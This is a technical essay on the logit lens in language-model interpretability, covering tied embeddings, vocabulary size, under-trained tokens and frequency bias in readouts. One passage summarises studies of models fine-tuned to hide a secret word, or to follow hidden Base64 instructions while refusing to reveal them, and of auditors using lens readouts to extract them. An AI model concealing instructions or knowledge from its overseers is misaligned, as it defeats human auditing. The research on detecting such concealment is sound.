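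The intervention did not improve the model either. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 35.71 to 36.64, and results on eight other benchmarks were mixed. Lopardo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that improving a shared matrix for one role makes it worse for the other. They also argue from tuned-lens measurements that tying makes the early layers less effective, but caution that later layers may compensate.

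## Does tying make the logit lens readable?

A common explanation of why the logit lens works on GPT-2 is that GPT-2 ties its embeddings. *Logit Lens & Attention Visualization*, a chapter of the online textbook Foundation Model Engineering, argues that tying keeps GPT-2's layers aligned with the output, whereas a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices can rotate its residual stream from layer to layer, which makes the lens produce garbage. The chapter gives BLOOM and Pythia as examples of this failure. Pythia is untied, but BLOOM is tied, so the BLOOM example contradicts the explanation.

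### The argument at its strongest

In "The capital of France is", the residual stream at "is" starts as the "is" row of $W_E$ and has to end close to the "Paris" column of $W_U$. In GPT-2 both vectors come from the same table, so $W_U$ can decode both ends of the stream. nostalgebraist introduced the lens in much this way in *interpreting GPT*, starting from the fact that the first and last vectors both make sense as tokens and then asking about the ones in between. If each layer changes the stream only a little, the vectors in the middle should be mixtures of the two ends, and $W_U$ should decode them too. In an untied model, $W_U$ is suited to decoding only the last vector.

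This sounds convincing, but a toy version gives a different result. Suppose the stream moves in a straight line from the input vector of token $i$ to the output vector of the predicted token $j$:

$$h = (1-t)\,e_i + t\,u_j$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. We assume that every vector has length 1 and that the vectors of different tokens are perpendicular. In a tied model $u_j = e_j$, so the lens gives the input token a logit of $1-t$ and the predicted token a logit of $t$. The input token has the highest logit until $t = 1/2$.

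In an untied model, $e_i$ is almost perpendicular to its own output vector and adds little to any logit. It will still align slightly with some other tokens' output vectors by chance. Among 50,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the largest cosine similarity with a given vector is about 0.1, so the predicted token's logit becomes the largest about a tenth of the way through.

If the layers change the residual stream gradually, tying makes the input easier to read from the intermediate layers and the prediction harder. If the layers rotate the stream arbitrarily, tying doesn't make the intermediate layers any easier to read. The stream in real models doesn't move in a straight line, but the toy version suggests that gradual change matters more for readability than the shared matrix does.

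### Sensible words and agreement

People call the logit lens readable when its top-ranked tokens are words that a person can connect with the text, but also when its distribution is close to the model's final output. Researchers measure that closeness with KL divergence or by counting matching top tokens.

A readout can be a sensible word without being informative about the prediction, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if the lens returns "is" at the position of "is", the word is readable but gives no information about the prediction. Common words can also be misleading. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top guesses read from early layers are mostly the ten most frequent tokens, even with a tuned lens (a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer). Words like "the" and "a" look reasonable in almost any sentence, so they are poor evidence that a layer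 has computed anything specific to the current one.

### Tied models on which the lens fails

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed to produce plausible predictions on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model.

BLOOM 560M, OPT-125M and GPT-Neo-2.7B all tie their embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-Neo-2.7B as tied, and *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) lists OPT as tied. Parameter counts provide an independent check. BLOOM 560M has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so its layers hold about 302 million parameters. One embedding matrix for its 250,880 tokens adds 257 million, for a total of 559 million. A second matrix would bring the total to about 816 million. The same calculation for OPT-125M gives 125 million parameters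 with one matrix and about 164 million with two. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives 2.65 billion with one and 2.78 billion with two.

One failure, which Belrose and colleagues found in BLOOM and OPT-125M, is that the lens's top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In BLOOM 560M, the lens also gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. The toy version predicts this for a tied model whose early layers leave most of the embedding in place. A person can recognise the word in the readout, but it is useless for predicting the next token. An untied model could keep the input embedding through just as many layers without the lens returning the input token, because $W_U$ would not decode the embedding back into that token.

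On GPT-Neo the readouts are mostly unlikely tokens. nostalgebraist had noticed this in a 2021 follow-up and tried a modified lens that keeps the model's last layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + f_L(h_\ell))\,W_U\big)$$

Including the last layer helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues tried it with GPT-Neo-2.7B on part of the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" and got nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32.

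Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that misleading examples in the prompt often affect a model's early layers less than its final output. According to Belrose and colleagues, this method could not be applied to BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the lens's predictions were too poor, even though both model families tie their embeddings.

### GPT-Neo's constant offset

GPT-Neo's embeddings share the large constant offset described earlier. Subtracting this offset from $W_U$ does not fix the lens, because it leaves the lens's predictions unchanged.

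Write each token's vector as $e_j = m + r_j$, where $m$ is the mean over all tokens and $r_j$ is what distinguishes token $j$. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the lens gives a stream vector $x$ the logits

$$x \cdot e_j = x \cdot m + x \cdot r_j$$

The first term adds the same amount to every token's logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The offset in the output matrix therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

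The offset in the stream does have an effect. At the input, $x = m + r_i$, which makes the part of the logit that depends on $j$

$$m \cdot r_j + r_i \cdot r_j$$

The term $m \cdot r_j$ raises the scores of the same tokens whatever the input is, which is why raw GPT-Neo embeddings all decode to one token. The length of $m$ is about 11 and that of a typical $r_j$ is about 3, so the input token's own $r_i \cdot r_i$ is about 9. An unrelated token will outrank the input token if it extends 0.82 further along $m$, since $11 \times 0.82 \approx 9$.

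Subtracting $m$ from the stream before decoding removes this fixed preference. A raw embedding then usually decodes to its own token, as in GPT-2, but this readout is also uninformative about the model's prediction.

Whether the subtraction would help in the middle layers depends on how much of $m$ remains there, and later layers may add their own offsets. If the only problem were a leftover constant that the last layer normally removes, keeping that layer should have helped much more than it did. The offset is probably one of several reasons the logit lens is hard to read on GPT-Neo.

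Tying may make this crowding more likely. *Representational Capacity* (2026) grouped models by overlap, meaning how far their token vectors are from perpendicular to one another, and nearly all of the models in the high-overlap group were tied. A few tied models had low overlap and some untied models had high overlap, so tying can't be the only cause.

### Why would the middle layers share the output's coordinates?

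nostalgebraist credited residual connections and weight decay, not tying, with keeping the coordinates stable. The equation for a layer shows why rotation isn't free. To turn the stream by a rotation $R$, a layer has to write the difference between the rotated vector and the old one:

$$f_\ell(h) = (R - I)\,h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a quarter turn, this update is 1.41 times as long as the vector itself, and the layer has to write it on top of whatever else it computes. A tied model pays this cost and so does an untied one.

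The lack of a privileged basis in the residual stream does not by itself make the lens unreadable, although this is another popular explanation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) finds that the raw lens is legible near the ends of a model and reads as noise in the middle, and attributes this to the missing basis. Nothing in the architecture singles out particular coordinates, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get an identical model. But $W_U$ would rotate too, and the lens would give exactly the same output. The lens breaks down only if the coordinates change between layers, and the layers themselves have to produce that change.

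In GPT-2, the input token mostly drops out of the top ranks after one layer, which is also a problem for the shared-coordinates argument. If the lens worked because GPT-2 starts and finishes in the same coordinates, the token should remain visible through many of the layers. nostalgebraist considered whether the model instead represents the token as the kind of word that tends to follow it. Early readouts should then look like guesses made without context. Many do, but just as many are nonsense, such as "Garland". How long the input token stays near the top also varies with context. In one passage, the first, second and third commas all behaved differently.

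Among these tied models, the lens works best on the one whose first layer displaces the input embedding most. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the input embedding persists through more layers, and the lens output is harder to read.

Residual connections and weight decay explain why the lens can work at all, but not why it works on GPT-2 and not on GPT-Neo, which also has residual connections. Explaining that difference requires looking at how much each model's layers change the residual stream, and the best measurements of this come from an untied model.

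### Untied models: Pythia and Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At each layer they compared the logit lens output with the model's final output, using KL divergence and the overlap between their top-five tokens. The lens and the final output agreed little in the first half of the network. Around the middle, the KL divergence began to fall and the overlap rose sharply.

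They also measured the size of each layer's update relative to the length of the residual stream vector. This ratio dropped at about the same depth and stayed low until the last few layers. From there on, the layers mostly reinforced directions already in the stream, whereas many earlier layers tended to erase them. So the lens's predictions start to match the output where the layers start to make small changes that build on the stream's existing contents. This is roughly the condition that nostalgebraist proposed, and here it appears in a model that does not tie its embeddings.

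An experiment that doesn't use the logit lens makes it less likely that the midpoint is an artefact of reading through $W_U$. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on predictions at later positions. Skipping layers in the first half had a large effect, while skipping layers in the second half had hardly any. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current position, which would explain why the lens, which reads next-token predictions, works there. They found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

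Pythia is harder to judge, because its input and output matrices are separate but somewhat related. Saldaña Ulloa scored their similarity on a scale from 0 for independent matrices to 1 for tied ones, and got between 0.23 and 0.35 for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the measures behind this score mostly ignore rotation, so they show that the two matrices arrange tokens in partly similar ways, not that they use the same directions. Each token's input and output vectors are close to perpendicular. If the logit lens needed both matrices to use the same directions, it should fail badly on Pythia.

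The logit lens could fairly be called noisy on Pythia, but it does not fail there as it does on BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues found that it predicted text less well than their tuned lens at every Pythia size, and that its quality varied more from one model to the next. But they did not list Pythia among the failures, and they got useful measurements from the logit lens in Pythia 12B. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model's answer had settled. The two were positively correlated on 9 of 11 tasks, at around 0.5 on several, and negatively correlated on the other two, at −0.10 and −0.34.

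### Words that the model never says

Some more recent work uses the lens to look for information that a model has but does not state. In this work, a lens output that matches the final prediction would be a failure, and the only measure of success is whether the lens produces sensible words.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the word did not appear in its training data or prompt. They averaged the lens's probabilities at layer 32 over the whole response, left out any words the model had written, and took the top candidate. This was the secret word in at least one of ten attempts for 35% of the models, and the figure rose to 75% when they took the top five candidates. Asking the model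 directly never worked, but another language model that just read the hints got the word for 95% of the models.

A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), covers both tied and untied models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues gave lens readouts to a smaller "auditor" model that had to guess a secret. Two of the secrets, a taboo word and the user's gender, were in versions of Gemma 2 9B, which is tied. The third was in Llama 3.3 70B, which is untied. That model followed instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters, and refused to reveal them.

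When the auditor's questions asked for the secret outright, interpretability methods including the lens improved its guesses about gender in Gemma and about the hidden instruction in Llama. They did little for the taboo word in Gemma. Cywiński and colleagues think that a model can refuse such a question without bringing the word to mind, in which case there is nothing for the lens to find. Whether the lens helped therefore varied more with the secret than with the tying. (It was also not the best method. Starting the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is", succeeded over 90% of the time for the gender and the hidden instruction.)

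In an early version of the follow-up, the taboo models were trained only on the game, and their activations leaned towards the secret all the time, which made the lens look better than it should. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data reduced the effect. The first study's models were also trained only on the game, so its 35% and 75% figures may be too high.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the logit lens to look for an unstated step in a model's reasoning. For example, to complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model needs to identify Spain, which nobody has mentioned. They measured how often the unstated name was among the lens's top 100 tokens at the point where the answer begins, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. For Gemma 4 E4B, which has tied embeddings, the difference was 0.78 in a group of late layers. When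 three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer and Gemma went along with them, it was 0.05 in the same layers.

Gemma's weights were the same in both conditions, so tying, which is a property of the weights, can't explain the difference. Ni and Zou found that the logit lens still ranked the name above the unrelated one, but rarely in the top 100. They found it in the top 100 more often with another lens that corrects for the later layers.

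Their preparatory tests offer some support for the common claim, since the tied model was the easiest to read on this task. In the untied Llama 3.1 8B, the readout did not reach 0.5 at any layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is untied if it follows Qwen3's pattern, it reached 0.5 only at layer 62 of 64. But the three models come from different companies and differ in size, vocabulary and training.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives a similar example for Gemma 3 4B. Given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens first produced "been", "not" and "a". The tokens "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

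The depths at which the lens becomes useful don't separate tied models from untied ones:

| Model | Embeddings | What the lens finds | From about layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | tied | any interpretable prediction | 21 of 32 | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | tied | the secret word | 30 of 42 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | tied | "spider" and "legs" | 26 of 34 | 76% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | tied | the unstated name, in the top 100 | 32 of 42 | 76% |
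| Llama 3.1 70B | untied | rising agreement with the output | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | probably untied | the unstated name, in the top 100 | 62 of 64 | 97% |

The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. But three generations of Gemma are readable only in roughly the last 30% of their layers, which would be surprising if tying made the middle of a network readable.

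### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Tying is neither sufficient nor necessary for the logit lens to be readable. The lens fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, which are all tied, but it has worked on untied Llama models. Its predictions increasingly match the output through the second half of Llama 3.1 70B's layers, it helped an auditor with Llama 3.3 70B, and it gave sensible words in Wang's example from Llama 2 7B.

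Tying could still help on average, since a few counterexamples can't rule that out. Lopardo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They trained the tuned lens on their three pairs of tied and untied models and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the final output. The tied model had the higher divergence in every pair, the opposite of what we would expect if tying kept early layers close to the output's coordinates. At the input, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied one, 17 for GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and 7 for Pythia-2.8B (untied), and 25 for Qwen3-4B (tied) and 12 for Qwen3-8B (untied).

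The figures for the GPT-Neo and Qwen3-4B tuned lenses are suspiciously large. A readout that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most $\log_2 |V|$ from the final output, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and 17.2 for Qwen3. Both lenses did worse than that, so their training had probably not converged, and the gaps in those pairs may reflect the lenses' training more than the models. The OLMo gap of 2.2 bits is more believable, and it also goes against the common claim. But it comes from one pair of models with somewhat different training data, and from a lens that can correct for a change of coordinates. Running the plain logit lens on the same two OLMo models, whose weights are public, would test the claim more directly.

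## What does vocabulary size change in a readout?

The two OLMo models make a fair comparison partly because they share a vocabulary, which models from different families seldom do. For example, vocabulary size increases from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 256,000 in Gemma 2. Several common measures of a readout change with vocabulary size, even if the models are otherwise alike.

| Vocabulary size | Example | KL ceiling (bits) | Average rank of a random token | Rank 100 as a share of the vocabulary | Rough size of the largest noise score |
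|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Llama 2 | 15.0 | 16,000 | 0.31% | 4.55 |
| 50,257 | GPT-2 | 15.6 | 25,100 | 0.20% | 4.65 |
| 128,256 | Llama 3 | 17.0 | 64,100 | 0.08% | 4.85 |
| 256,000 | Gemma 2 | 18.0 | 128,000 | 0.04% | 4.99 |

### KL divergence, entropy and bits per byte

Suppose that an early layer holds no information about the next token, and the lens gives every token the same probability, $1/|V|$. If the model's final distribution is $p$, the KL divergence from $p$ to this uniform guess $u$ is

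$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{1/|V|} = \log_2 |V| - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the final output, which is zero when the model is certain. An equally uninformative readout of "Paris" can therefore score up to 15.0 bits in Llama 2 and 18.0 bits in Gemma 2. Those three bits are more than the 2.2-bit gap between the tied and untied OLMo models.

The ceiling applies to a uniform guess, but a lens that is confident about the wrong token can do worse, as the tuned lenses for GPT-Neo and Qwen3-4B did. The reverse divergence, from $u$ to $p$, has no ceiling even for a uniform guess, because it grows without limit as the model's final probabilities for unlikely tokens approach zero. A KL figure is therefore hard to compare with anything unless the study gives both the direction and the vocabulary size.

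Entropy has the same ceiling. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the logit lens output at each layer in 12 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The entropy profiles grouped by family rather than by model size. Models in one family often share a vocabulary, so vocabulary size could explain some of this grouping. If a noisy readout has normally distributed logits with a moderate standard deviation $\sigma$, its entropy is about $\ln|V| - \sigma^2/2$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A larger vocabulary therefore raises the entropy at noisy layers but barely changes it at layers where one token has nearly all the probability.

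Ali and colleagues standardised the profiles before feeding them to a classifier, which should reduce the problem. Vocabulary size also can't explain the whole pattern. Llama 3's vocabulary is more than twice the size of GPT-2's, but the Llama profiles start at low entropy and the GPT profiles at high entropy.

A larger vocabulary also usually has longer tokens, so each prediction covers more text and losses per token aren't directly comparable. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total number of bits over a passage by the passage's length in bytes. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. If the first model's readout has a loss of 2.0 bits per token and the second's has a loss of 2.4, the totals are 500 and 480 bits, or 0.50 and 0.48 bits per byte. The second is slightly better per byte, even though its loss per token is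 higher. Belrose and colleagues give one of their KL results in bits per byte.

The correction suits averages over long passages but doesn't help with a single readout, such as the rank of "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

### What does rank 100 mean?

A token at rank 100 in Llama 2 is in the top 0.31% of the vocabulary, which corresponds to rank 800 in Gemma 2. Dividing the rank by $|V|$ adjusts for vocabulary size but can overcorrect.

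Suppose that 99 plausible English words outrank the right answer in a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. If the developers had chosen a vocabulary with 224,000 more tokens, all from other scripts and all ranked far below the answer, the answer would still be at rank 100. Its rank divided by $|V|$ would be eight times smaller, even though the prediction was no better. If the readout is close to noise, the extra tokens spread evenly through the ranking, so the raw rank gets eight times larger and the rank divided by $|V|$ stays the same. Real readouts fall somewhere in between, so it is safest to report both measures.

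A fixed rank cut-off is also harder to reach by chance when the vocabulary is larger. Ni and Zou counted how often an unstated name reached the top 100 tokens in Gemma 4 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma has twice as many tokens, so a name is about half as likely to reach the top 100 by chance. Gemma still had the higher rate, so vocabulary size does not explain that result.

### Do more candidates mean more noise?

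With more candidates there are more chances for a wrong token to come out on top by luck. If the scores of $|V|$ tokens are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest is roughly

$$\sqrt{2 \ln |V|}$$

which rises only from 4.55 to 4.99 between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. (At these sizes the formula runs about 0.4 too high, but it gets the growth right.) Eight times as many tokens raise the noise floor by about a tenth.

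The width of the residual stream, $d$, affects the noise floor of a readout more than vocabulary size does. The cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random direction has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the highest similarity expected by chance among $|V|$ random directions is about $\sqrt{2\ln|V|/d}$. This noise floor is about 0.17 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.08 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.07 for Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 has the highest of the three, although its vocabulary is only a fifth the size of Gemma's.

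Vocabulary size affects probabilities much more than ranks. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and every other logit is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the other tokens add about $1.65\,|V|$ to the softmax denominator. The right answer gets a probability of 29% with 32,000 tokens and 5% with 256,000, although it ranks first by a wide margin in both cases. A study that uses a probability threshold to define the layer where an answer "appears" would probably find a later layer in the model with the larger vocabulary.

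These estimates treat the columns of $W_U$ as independent, but they aren't. Near-duplicate tokens get similar scores, which reduces noise because there are fewer independent chances for a high score by luck. Longer columns increase noise by producing larger scores, and a direction that many columns share can raise the scores of thousands of tokens at once, as in GPT-Neo. I would trust the formula for how slowly noise grows with vocabulary size, but not for the noise level in a particular model.

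A model with far more tokens than dimensions also faces a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. The final vector has only $d$ numbers, so the logits over all contexts form a matrix of rank at most $d$, and the model cannot produce every possible distribution over $|V|$ tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model with as few as two dimensions can still give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. The harm they measure is in training, where the output matrix discards 95–99% of the norm of the logit gradient before the gradient reaches the layers.

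A logit lens can never rank a token first if that token's column in the unembedding matrix lies inside the convex hull of the other columns. This would hold at every layer, since the lens uses the same matrix throughout. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes a search for such tokens in many public language and translation models. Only 13 models had any, all of them translation models, and the tokens were noisy and infrequent. The low-rank bottleneck is therefore not a good explanation for an unreadable lens.

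### One idea, several tokens

Vocabulary size affects which tokens a readout can list, as well as how many. The splits below, invented for illustration, show this for "The capital of Iceland is" under three tokenizers.

| Vocabulary | Tokens for "Reykjavik" | Best possible readout at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Rey + k + jav + ik | "Rey" |
| Medium | Rey + kjavik | "Rey" |
| Large | Reykjavik | "Reykjavik", with variants such as "reykjavik" close behind |

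All three models could represent the answer equally well. But a person who sees "Rey" in the readout may think of "Reynolds" or dismiss the token as nonsense. The lens predicts one token at a time, so the rest of the name can't appear as the prediction until the next position.

The number of tokens in an answer also correlates with how late the answer appears. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses a tuned lens to track factual answers that the models got right. In Pythia 6.9B, one-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 of 32, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were about 20 and 25. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

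If a larger vocabulary turns a three-token name into a single token, the answer may appear many layers earlier in the readout. How much earlier is unclear, because the one-token and three-token answers were different facts, and three-token names are likely to be rarer. When the models recalled a wrong fact, answers with more tokens did not take more layers on average, so the token count can't be the whole cause.

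Whole-word tokens create a different problem because they often come in several versions. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" in the input embeddings of six models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. Most were "run" with a capital letter, a leading space or a full stop in front. "Running" and "runner" were not among the closest. For the two word families with the cleanest measurements, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were such variants. The pattern held in both tied and untied models, and in the tied ones these vectors are also the columns that the lens uses.

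Tokens with similar unembedding columns get similar logits. Five equally likely variants of the right answer would each get a fifth of its probability, and they could fill the top five places in the readout even though they all express the same answer. A researcher who tracks only one variant will underestimate the answer's total probability.

Synonyms and translations also spread an idea across more columns, while a word with two meanings combines two ideas in one column. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a prompt about a programmer who reproduces a crash, ending with "and filed a". The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect", but the column for "bug" is the same whether the text is about software or beetles. They break each column into a small number of shared features and find that features related to software defects account for much of the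 gap.

The features also help when two readouts use different languages. He et al. compared two Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B, which are logit lenses with a correction estimated from sample text. One used English text and the other Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, although both were applied to identical vectors. Two lenses estimated from different samples of the same language differed at most 10% of the time. In up to 78% of cases, the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens still had the same dominant feature. The vectors probably represented one idea, and the choice of sample text determined which language's token ranked first.

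Vocabulary size matters for the claim that multilingual models work through English in their middle layers, which rests partly on English words in logit lens readouts. According to a course page from Northeastern University, $W_U$ may map most vectors onto English more readily because most of its training text was English, or the pattern may come from tokenization. A small vocabulary makes both more likely. If an idea has a whole-word token in English but only fragments in Hindi, a person would recognise only the English word in the readout.

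### Tokens that the model hardly learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. A famous example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's tokenizer that made some models behave strangely. Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of models for under-trained tokens like this one in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

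The gradient given earlier moves an output vector towards the final vector $h$ only when its token is the correct answer. An untrained token is never the correct answer, so its vector only moves away from the final vectors. The vectors of all untrained tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, opposite to the average final vector. Land and Bartolo suggest that a model can then rule out all these tokens by keeping a constant component in its final vectors that gives each of them a very negative logit.

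A middle-layer vector may not have that component, $c$, yet. Suppose the untrained tokens' output vectors are all close to $-\alpha c$ for some positive $\alpha$. At the end of the network, these tokens get a logit of about $-\alpha\|c\|^2$. If a middle-layer vector has nothing along $c$, their logits are near zero, which ranks them among ordinary tokens. If it points somewhat away from $c$, their logits are positive, and they can all rank near the top. This is a prediction from Land and Bartolo's account, since they did not test lenses, but it would explain readouts full of unrelated tokens.

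Padding columns should behave the same way, since they are never the correct token either. Pythia has 50,277 real tokens by Land and Bartolo's count, including extra tokens for runs of spaces, so 27 of its 50,304 columns are padding. Anyone using a lens can remove these columns before the softmax without losing any real tokens.

Tying changes how to find under-trained tokens. In an untied model, a token that never occurs gets no input gradient. Its input vector stays at its small starting value or, if the developers use weight decay, shrinks towards zero, so a short row in $W_E$ is a good sign that the token is under-trained. In a tied model, the output updates keep changing the shared vector, so its length is no longer a reliable sign. Land and Bartolo instead average the vectors of known unused tokens, such as reserved placeholders, and look for other tokens whose vectors point in the same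 direction. This method requires some known unused tokens to start from.

For a lens, I think the second method is better in untied models too. The lens uses $W_U$, and checking for short rows in $W_E$ would miss a token that occurs only as input, such as the marker that opens a text. That token's input vector is well trained, but its output vector was never trained on an example where the token was the correct prediction.

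Tying also matters when the prompt contains an under-trained token. At that token's position, the residual stream starts close to zero in an untied model, whereas in a tied model it starts as a vector in the direction that all under-trained tokens share. The tied model's first readouts at that position may well be a list of other under-trained tokens.

To confirm their candidates, Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. Command R+ in the table is a model from Cohere.

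| Model | Embeddings | Vocabulary size | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 32,000 | 20 | 639 |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 50,257 | 67 | 999 |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 |
| Command R+ 104B | tied | 255,029 | 75 | 5,012 |
| Gemma 1 2B | tied | 256,000 | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma 1 7B | tied | 256,000 | 800 | 5,117 |

Larger vocabularies tend to have more of these tokens, but the two Gemma models share a vocabulary and their counts differ fourfold, while Command R+ has hardly more than GPT-2. Land and Bartolo attribute much of the variation to how well the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer on other data, had 200 confirmed tokens. The count for Gemma 2B is probably too low, since they tested only 2% of its vocabulary and more than half of those tokens failed.

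Many of the confirmed tokens are leftovers from how tokenizers are built. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. " TheNitrome" is in GPT-2's vocabulary only because it is an intermediate piece of the username " TheNitromeFan". Gemma has many such fragments in different scripts, along with many under-trained tokens that contain an archaic German form of the letter s. A readout that contains tokens like these gives little information about what a layer computes.

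What developers put in the vocabulary can matter as much as its size. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers of similar size in tied Llama 3.2 1B models, using added dummy tokens as known examples of untrained tokens. The tokenizers share 90% of their tokens. The one that filled the last 10% with multi-word phrases produced far fewer suspicious tokens than the one that kept adding pieces of words.

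*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers with a looser test, in which a token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The test fails 19.5% of the vocabulary in Mistral 7B (32,000 tokens), 17.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and 13.8% in Gemma 4 31B (262,144 tokens), so the share does not grow with vocabulary size. But it fails only 12.4% in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary as the 8B model. This suggests that the test partly measures general ability, so these figures shouldn't be read as counts of under-trained tokens.

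Tang and colleagues replaced such tokens in the model's input with equivalent sequences of better-learned tokens. This changes the number of tokens in a passage, so they measured loss per byte, which fell by 8.4% on average in passages with failing tokens.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports the opposite problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where groups of unwanted tokens dominate some of the strongest directions of the output matrix, apparently because those tokens were too common in the training text. A small component of the residual stream along one of these directions would be enough to raise the group's tokens in a readout.

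### Common tokens score well whatever the input

A few tokens make up much of any text. For the four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, whose vocabularies range from 32,000 to 128,256 tokens, the ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of English Wikipedia. A readout that always favours these tokens will often rank the correct token highly without using the context.

GPT-2 has a built-in source of such a preference. Its final LayerNorm has a learned bias, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit at every layer the lens reads. In an informal experiment that compared the logit lens with a Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small, this amount correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Without it, the median rank of the model's eventual top token in the earliest readout worsened from 43 to 910 out of 50,257. Most of the first layer's apparent progress toward the answer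 therefore came from a constant that is the same for every input. The original logit lens plots left this bias out, which is one reason their early layers may look worse than those in later work.

The experiment also showed how misleading rank can be. A Jacobian lens with 99% of its entries set to zero beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

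The top-ranked token can behave differently from the average rank. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. With the plain logit lens, most top guesses at early layers fall outside the 1,000 most common tokens. A poor readout would produce this result in any of these models, since even a random guess would fall outside the top 1,000 97% of the time with Llama 2's vocabulary and 99% of the time with Llama 3's.

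The researchers tested whether the tuned lens favours common tokens only because they appear so often in training. They cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and it was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This makes a training artefact less likely. But a lens that can't extract anything useful from a layer gets its lowest loss by predicting common tokens, so the result is weak evidence that these predictions come from the layer itself.

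Belrose and colleagues measured a lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the model's average output. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers for the logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B. The divergence between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared was 0.0068 bits. They conclude that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's output does.

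Vocabulary size complicates that conclusion. A lens whose probabilities averaged out to uniform would have a KL divergence of $\log_2|V|$ minus the entropy of the token frequencies. For English text with a tokenizer like GPT-Neo's, that entropy is probably around 10 or 11 bits, which gives a divergence of about 5 bits. The measured bias could therefore come largely from the lens giving common tokens too little probability, and the same error would produce a larger divergence in a model with a larger vocabulary.

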